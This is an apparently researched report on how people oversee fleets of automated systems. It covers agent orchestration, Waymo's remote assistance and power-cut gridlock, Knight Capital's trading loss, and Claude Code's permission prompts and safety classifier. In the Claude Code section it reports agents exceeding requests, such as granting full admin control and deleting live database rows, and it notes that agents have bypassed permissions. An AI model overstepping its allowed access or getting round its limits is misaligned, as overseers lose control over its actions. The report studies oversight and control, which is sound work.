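With enough agents, someone or something has to decide which ones the operator looks at. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing hundreds of agents as mainly this problem of allocating attention. Olsen and Goodrich had already seen the difficulty with letting software choose. If it directs the operator to whichever robot is making the least progress, it will keep choosing a robot with a broken wheel, although it may be best to abandon that robot. If it shows each robot in turn, one that needs urgent help has to wait.

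*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), a design for supervising AI agents, extends the idea of commanding by plan to office and household tasks. In one example, a user asks for help with a trip to San Francisco. One agent, the orchestrator, turns the request into goals such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The user can correct these goals before the orchestrator gives each one to a more specialised agent. The screen shows whether each goal is on track and hides the individual steps unless the user opens them.

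A separate checking program compares the results with conditions the system recorded at the start, such as a confirmed ticket under $400. If the flight lands too late for an evening show, the program marks both goals, pauses only the tasks they affect, and suggests repairs. Zhou justifies the design with earlier research on robot swarms, which found that a person's effort grows at least in proportion to the number of groups they direct. Giving orders to one orchestrator should avoid that growth. Zhou planned user studies but had not yet run any, so there is no evidence of how many agents a person could supervise this way or how many mistakes they would catch.

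An accurate summary can leave out important details. A ticket for $390 meets the condition even if it is non-refundable, or if the agent gave the traveller's passport number to a dubious website to get it. The user sees that the goal is complete and has no reason to open the details. The screen also depends on how the orchestrator interpreted the request. If that interpretation was wrong and the user did not catch it at the start, the checking program will approve work that meets the wrong condition. When the evidence is a web page or an image, another language model has to interpret it before the program can check it, which can introduce another error.

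OrchVis users rely on a summary, much as Captain Rogers did on the Vincennes. Mitchell and colleagues object that developers generally let agents decide how to present their own work. They argue that a human in the loop is a real solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop." OrchVis partly meets this objection because users can open the underlying steps, but it is designed so that they usually don't need to.

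One remedy is for the operator to review a random sample of completed work, whatever the summary shows. If the refund employee reads 30 complete records a day and an agent's hidden fault affects 5% of refunds, there is a 79% chance that at least one record contains the fault. If the fault affects one refund in a thousand, the chance is 3%, and the employee would need about a month for an even chance of seeing it.

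## Driverless taxis that ask for help: Waymo and the San Francisco power cut of 2025

At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, the cars' software selects what people look at, whereas the refund employee who reads 30 complete records a day picks which ones to open. The cars drive themselves, but when the software can't determine something with confidence, it sends a query to a person in an operations centre, who might check whether the last passenger has left or suggest a path around a parked lorry. Waymo calls this remote assistance.

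Waymo described the arrangement in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, one of several replies his office published (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Each question from a car goes to an available assistant trained in that type of request. The assistant sends back a fact or a suggestion, usually within seconds, and then waits for a question from another car. The software controls the car throughout and can reject the suggestion, for example if a cyclist is about to cross the proposed path. The software resolves most of its questions before anyone answers.

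Waymo's assistants don't steer the cars. The company has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. Tesla told Markey that its operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

### The machine chooses when a person decides

Remote assistance doesn't fit neatly under management by consent or management by exception, because what happens when nobody answers depends on the car's situation. The car carries on once its software has settled the question, and otherwise it waits or pulls over.

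The design removes the task that people did worst in the drone simulator, which was noticing that a machine needed attention. But Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so nobody is watching when a car heads into trouble that its software doesn't detect. People would catch more of the software's mistakes if it requested help more often, but with too many requests they couldn't keep up.

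Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies that replied to Markey had assured him that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is convincing if the advice is to take a path that would hit a cyclist the car can see. But when the car asks for help because its software can't interpret the scene, the software has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

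Markey also objected that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Signals typically take 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The delay would matter a great deal if the assistants steered the cars, but it hardly matters when they take several seconds to answer a question. His complaint that they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one is stronger, because some answers depend on American traffic law. Waymo says it trains them on the rules where its cars drive.

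### Forty-three cars per person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The number of cars on the road per assistant is lower because some cars are always charging or parked. Some of the 70 assistants belong to a team that deals with collisions and the police.

Waymo refused to give Markey its ratio of operators to vehicles, which it considers confidential, and none of the seven companies would say how often people help their cars. Published figures do allow a rough upper limit on the time Waymo's assistants spend per trip. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time. Even with no idle time, the assistants could spend no more than about 106 seconds on the average trip.

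This is consistent with Waymo's claim that the cars mostly drive without help. It also explains how one assistant can cover more vehicles than operators could manage in most drone simulators. The assistants answer short questions and don't follow a mission from beginning to end.

### The power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point, 130,000 customers had no power, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported.

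Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could also ask an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the requests for confirmation spiked and a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. People filmed several of them standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, and *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars freezing mid-ride.

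A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, someone may have to move one car before another can leave. This is difficult if each assistant answers a question about a single car and nobody is responsible for the whole junction.

Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the dark traffic lights. That is plausible, since the police had to direct traffic by hand, but Waymo has an interest in saying so. The company did not say how many requests for help the cars had sent or how long they had waited for a response.

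As the power cut continued, city officials urged people to stay off the streets. Waymo then paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. A few people could do this for the whole fleet because they gave one order instead of answering each car's request for help.

Three days later, Waymo announced that it was sending the cars software that takes account of regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and to keep updating its training for police and firefighters. It did not list hiring more assistants among its immediate steps.

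Waymo's main remedy was therefore to let the cars make more of these decisions themselves. This makes sense if the assistants nearly always told the cars to go ahead. But if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, the new software has to prevent those mistakes instead. Waymo has not published how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

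Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests for help by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. This works well as long as the cars need help for unrelated reasons.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks one question an hour on average, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Twelve assistants would be busy about 70% of the time, which is roughly where performance began to suffer in earlier studies. If the questions are independent, the company will usually get between about 940 and 1,060 an hour. With only ten cars, it would expect ten questions an hour and could easily get 16. A larger fleet therefore seems to need proportionally fewer spare staff.

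Then the traffic lights fail and 300 cars request help within the same minute. Answering them takes 150 minutes of work, so the twelve assistants need twelve and a half minutes, even if no other car asks for help. The company would need 150 assistants to finish within a minute. By the time the last car gets its answer, the first has probably reached another junction without working lights and asked again. The queue calculation for drones doesn't cover such a surge.

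Waymo can transfer work automatically if one of its four operations centres fails, which protects it against losing staff but not against a surge in requests from its cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will call in more of them or reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. That should help when demand builds up over an hour, but less when a power cut happens with hundreds of cars already on the road.

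A better approach is to let one answer cover many cars. An assistant could confirm once that the lights are out across a district and that every car there should treat them as four-way stops. As with the drone swarm's plans, one mistake would then affect all 300 cars. Cars also need somewhere to wait without obstructing traffic. Stopping is usually sensible when one car can't work out how to proceed, but at a busy junction it gives the cars behind another reason to request help.

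Software agents can cause the same kind of surge. If the shop's payment provider goes down, all fifty refund agents may refer their next case to the employee at the same time.

### California withdraws permission for freeways

Remote assistance also can't prevent a mistake if the software never flags uncertainty. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

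California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from all the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there had been no collision.

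The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California halt to freeway rides was the company's second that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026).

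The DMV's order is human-in-command in the sense that people decided where a machine may operate at all. The DMV didn't have to judge individual trips or respond to cars' requests for help, and the same order would have worked for a fleet ten times as large. It was also less disruptive than withdrawing the whole permit, because Waymo could continue on city streets. But the order came after the failures, and it stopped every freeway ride, including the great majority that presumably went well.

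The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own figure and predates the November incidents. It combines all roads, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, and it doesn't count blocked streets or delayed ambulances. But a company can handle requests for help badly during a power cut and still have a very good crash record. If the passengers who lost their freeway rides drove themselves instead, barring the cars from freeways may have led to more injuries.

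### How many drones may one pilot supervise?

Regulators can also limit the number of machines per person in advance. In the United States, a pilot may normally fly only one small drone at a time, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this rule.

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the delivery company Wing let one pilot supervise up to 50 drones, the most in three recent approvals. It was valid from May to August 2025. The drones had to follow planned routes inside an electronic boundary, in places closed to anyone not involved in the operation, and each needed an independent system for ending its flight safely if the controls failed. A separate FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lets one pilot at Zipline, another delivery company, supervise up to ten drones until July 2027. Zipline must also post observers to watch for other aircraft, and may not carry other people's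 property for payment on these flights. Neither waiver lets a pilot send a fleet of drones to customers' homes. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) to the manufacturer Hylio set the limit at three for farm drones weighing more than 55 pounds.

The FAA gave the same reason for both waivers, that the company had "established adequate mitigations for risks". Wing's certificate cites no measurement of how many drones a person can follow. The company may have supplied one in its application, which the certificate relies on for details of the crew and equipment. The published certificate shows only that the FAA accepted the figure of 50 for one company under strict conditions, so the figure should not be read as a finding about human attention.

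The FAA's conditions probably matter more than the number of drones. It required Wing to program automatic emergency actions, such as returning to base, descending or holding position. If all 50 drones lost contact at once, the pilot would not have to tell each one what to do.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a permanent rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Larger operators would need flight coordinators to oversee the drones and step in if necessary, but these coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate. Supply Chain Dive reported that a basic permit would allow a delivery company up to 100 drones. That limit applies to the company's fleet, not the number each person supervises. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule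 was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

China long applied a much stricter ratio of roughly one remote operator for every three robotaxis, but has since relaxed it, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. At that ratio, the company with 1,000 cars would have 333 assistants, enough to answer 300 simultaneous questions immediately, but on an ordinary day they would be busy about 2.5% of the time. With one assistant for every 50 cars, the company would have 20, and the last of the 300 cars would wait seven and a half minutes.

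A regulator worried about another power cut could instead ask a company to show how long, and where, its cars would wait if a third of them requested help within a minute. The company could pass this test with more staff, better software or a single command to every car.

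## Automated trading: Knight Capital's loss and the limits regulators require

A driverless taxi can send a person a question and wait a few seconds for the answer. A share-trading program can place thousands of orders in that time, so nobody can approve them one by one. Trading firms rely instead on limits set in advance. At the broker Knight Capital, some of these limits existed only as numbers that staff were supposed to remember.

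Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

The program was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

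Knight's loss began with a function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it from sending small orders once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never retested Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

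When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automated emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30.

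### Why watching the screen did not help

Senior staff noticed the problem, so this was not a failure of vigilance like the ones in Mackworth's experiments. As the market opened, they saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. They couldn't quickly tell what was wrong, because the account collected trades from several sources.

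Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions only after trades happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits, so the person watching it had to know that the account's limit was $2 million. Exceeding that limit had no effect on outgoing orders.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit that actually blocked orders would have stopped the router almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in under a minute.

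Instead, Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because it was the most recent change. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg then handled the flagged orders on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The staff could have disconnected the router without understanding Power Peg, but this would have interrupted service to ordinary customers, and that is a hard decision for a technician to make alone in the first few minutes. If Knight had told its staff to disconnect the router when they couldn't explain a malfunction within five minutes, the unwanted positions would have been roughly a ninth as large.

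### The market access rule

A federal rule already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it had applied in full since the end of November 2011. The rule covers brokers who trade directly on an exchange, including those who let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

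The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's system to check each order before it reaches the market. The system must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total credit or capital threshold. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. These checks must be under the broker's direct control, so customers can't loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

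The rule leaves the thresholds to the broker. The Pentagon's directive also requires limits without setting their size, but a broker that sets its limits too high could lose its own money.

The SEC objected mainly to where Knight had placed its checks. Most of them examined orders before they entered the router, but the fault was inside it. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have revealed the problem. Knight also capped the prices of the router's orders, but the cap didn't apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

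Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders. It evidently knew how to build something similar, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

The SEC also faulted how Knight had reviewed its checks. Knight's compliance staff listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after an exercise. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send bad orders.

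Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the error had cost it, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had already required working limits for months, but Knight still lacked them.

### Warnings, monitors and hard limits against the same mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's British subsidiary meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million, but a typing mistake raised the amount to $444 billion. The error tested several kinds of control at once. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm, describes what each control did.

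A trader could override the order system's soft blocks but not its hard blocks. The mistake set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks. They all appeared in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The system let the trader dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest, and the trader did. This was management by consent, in a form that made it easy to consent without reading.

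Citigroup's hard blocks did better, stopping $255 billion of the order, according to the other regulator, the FCA. The other $189 billion went on to a trading algorithm. A hard block on the order's total value, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had, would have stopped all of it. The firm later cut its limit on any single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

Two teams were supposed to monitor the trades. One used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. The other was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

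A person did stop this error, which complicates the case against monitoring. But unlike Knight's staff, the trader knew what the order should have been and could end it with one cancellation. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion after 15 minutes. Slowing a machine down can make a human veto useful again, at least where speed isn't the reason for using the machine.

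ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that firms must have hard blocks, and that traders should not be able to override them or get round them by splitting an order. It strongly recommends soft blocks but doesn't require them. It also expects firms to catch loops by comparing the running total of small orders with the original customer order, the check that Knight's router lacked. The briefing explains binding rules but is not itself binding.

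### Circuit breakers

A broker's limits apply to its own orders, but exchanges also have limits, called circuit breakers, that stop everyone from trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, all share trading halts when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, drops 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13% and 20% (Optiver, *5 things you should know about*). Before 2020, these halts had happened only once, in 1997, according to TD Ameritrade (2020). Trading then halted on four days in March 2020.

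Individual stocks have their own price bands, which the SEC approved in 2012. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, says the bands for the largest companies double in width during the last 25 minutes of the trading day. A limit can therefore vary with conditions without requiring anyone to make a decision at the time.

South Korea's exchange halts trading when its main index falls by 8%, 15% or 20%. The first two halts last 20 minutes and the third closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The exchange halted trading on 28 July 2026 after the index had been down more than 8% for over a minute. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the index fell more than 8% again the next day and the exchange halted trading for the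 eighth time that year.

The halt on 28 July gave people 20 minutes to think, but many evidently still wanted to sell. A circuit breaker halts trading whether the selling is a panic or a sensible reaction to bad news. It also prevents people who urgently need to sell from doing so, and some may rush to sell if they expect a halt.

A market-wide circuit breaker would not have helped much against Knight's error either. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out. Yet the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

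### AI agents that trade

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. In January 2026 Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, listed agents that execute trades among the kinds firms were beginning to explore. His *Emerging Trend in GenAI* created no new requirements and reminded firms that FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply whatever technology they use. ESMA wants firms to allow for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. It adds that trading still counts as algorithmic when a person authorises the orders, so the rules on algorithmic trading still apply.

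FINRA went further on 7 December 2026. It suggested safeguards that include giving agents no access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts, keeping detailed activity logs, and establishing clear authority to shut agents down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

Some brokers' customers already use agents to trade. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), customers of the broker Robinhood can review each action or let the agent trade without asking. Robinhood treats the agent's decisions as the customer's own, and warns that agents may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

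The market access rule presumably covers these orders, since it applies to customers who trade through a broker. But its thresholds protect the broker and the market, so an agent could lose a customer's entire savings in small, correctly priced trades without reaching a threshold. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size for such agents. They also worried that agents with similar training might all sell at once. Each order could then be within its broker's limits, and only a circuit breaker would respond to the combined selling.

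### When advance limits work

Limits set in advance work unusually well in trading because every order has a price and a size, software can add up the positions before it sends the next order, and all orders pass through a connection where the broker can check them. Refunds are similar, so a ceiling on each payment and another on the hourly total protect the refund shop well.

No such number measures the harm an email or a code change could do. A company can limit an agent to 100 emails a day, but a single email with a patient's medical records could do more damage than the other 99. The company can also restrict whom the agent writes to and which files it opens, but this limits harm only indirectly, by limiting the agent's reach.

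Knight's mistake was a faulty software update. No limit on the size of a code change would have caught it, because the technician's error was leaving one server unchanged. A limit on the firm's trading positions would have contained the loss within seconds, whatever the cause. So when a company can't measure how dangerous an agent's action is, it may still be able to cap a later consequence, such as money spent or records deleted. A cap doesn't work for a leaked secret, because the first measurable consequence may already be the full harm.

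Stopping an agent also has to leave its work in an acceptable state. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. An agent that halts while moving customer records between two databases may leave some in both and some in neither. A designer can have it finish or undo the current record first, but an agent halfway through a negotiation has no equally obvious place to stop.

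The agent must also be unable to get around the limit. ESMA's warning about traders who split up blocked orders applies equally to an agent trying to finish a task. Some AI agents have already bypassed software permissions that their owners relied on.

Even well-made limits are harder to keep in place as a fleet grows, because false stops become more frequent. Suppose each agent's limit stops it by mistake on one day in a hundred. With one agent, this is a minor nuisance. With 50 agents, assuming the mistakes are independent, the company has at least one false stop on about 40% of days, and with 200 agents, on about 87%. Whoever has to restart the agents will soon want to raise the limits. ESMA expects a trading firm's risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to a hard block. A company with a large fleet of agents has the same reason not to leave that decision to the person who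 has to restart them.

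## Coding agents that ask permission: the data from Claude Code

A trading firm can cap the value of an order, but no comparable figure measures the harm of a command that deletes files or publishes code. Developers of coding agents often started by having a person approve each action. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and changes software on a programmer's computer. To fix a failing test, for example, it reads the relevant files, edits some and runs commands, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it.

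According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default paused before every command and file change until the programmer approved or refused it. This was management by consent, so the agent could not do damage or make progress while the programmer was away.

If one programmer runs ten agents that each ask for permission 30 times an hour, and each command takes 15 seconds to read, reading an hour's prompts takes 75 minutes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this kind of review as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

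### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a programmer who reads every one will also approve 97%, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

But many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python. A rule that broad is technically a limit set in advance, but it hardly restricts what the agent can do.

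Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how users' habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

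Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work. This is plausible, and part of the increase in interruptions follows automatically, because someone who approves every command can refuse one instead of interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

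The interruptions are also weak evidence about safety. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A programmer who is very good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the code can still miss a command that would publish a password. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in.

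### The study with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

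The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI system that judges whether an action is safe, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
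|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the testers could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share by about half a percentage point, and that person would have had to answer every prompt. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise.

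Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. One would expect this pattern from approval fatigue, and it resembles the decline in the laboratory vigilance experiments. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly anyway.

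Even early in the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue can explain why the share they caught fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain most of the misses. If a company only reduced the number of prompts, its reviewers might still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Working programmers may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code. The testers had nothing to lose if a command erased it and little reason to know which files mattered. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they couldn't recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether some people would catch such commands reliably. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the comparison.

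These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the rate for professionals, but they probably don't reverse the result for the average user. If programmers were three times as good with their own code, they would catch about 41%, still less than half the classifier's rate.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. For example, people might choose manual approval because a task is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

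### Approving the plan instead of each command

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a proposal without changing the program. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review each edit, or ask for changes.

A plan is probably easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language, which the programmer can compare with what they wanted. Reviewing plans also takes less time overall. If each of ten agents submits one plan an hour and each plan takes three minutes to read, the programmer spends 30 minutes an hour reading plans. They spend 12 times as long on each plan as they did on each command in the earlier example, but the total is less than half the 75 minutes that the prompts took.

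But the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch danger. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for a different one, so many of the rejected plans were presumably harmless. The figure suggests people read plans and have opinions about them. Anthropic didn't report an experiment in which a plan contained a dangerous step.

A good plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out, and people who find the plan reasonable may overlook this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

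In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

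The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked sensible.

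For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the evidence for it. When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the ordinary display. Their accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one. The paper's averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 out of 24.

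The new display did make participants more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused this. The researchers had prepared the ticks from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

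These participants knew their job was to find errors, had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web themselves. They still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Each study had only 12 people and involved web research instead of programming, so the exact rates may not transfer to coding agents. But like the tester study, the results suggest that tired reviewers are only part of the problem, because a person can read an agent's work attentively and still check the wrong part of it.

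### A second model reviews the commands

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the permission prompts, became the default for new sessions on several of its plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless someone has set a different default or the organisation uses the settings for American health-data law.

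Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version, in which the agent could read files and edit those in the project without review, since a programmer can check and undo the edits later. Most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, went to the classifier. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

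The classifier first made a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasoned at length only about the actions it had flagged. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the second step reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

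When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the task. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it because the role went far beyond the request.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without anyone to ask, it stops. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

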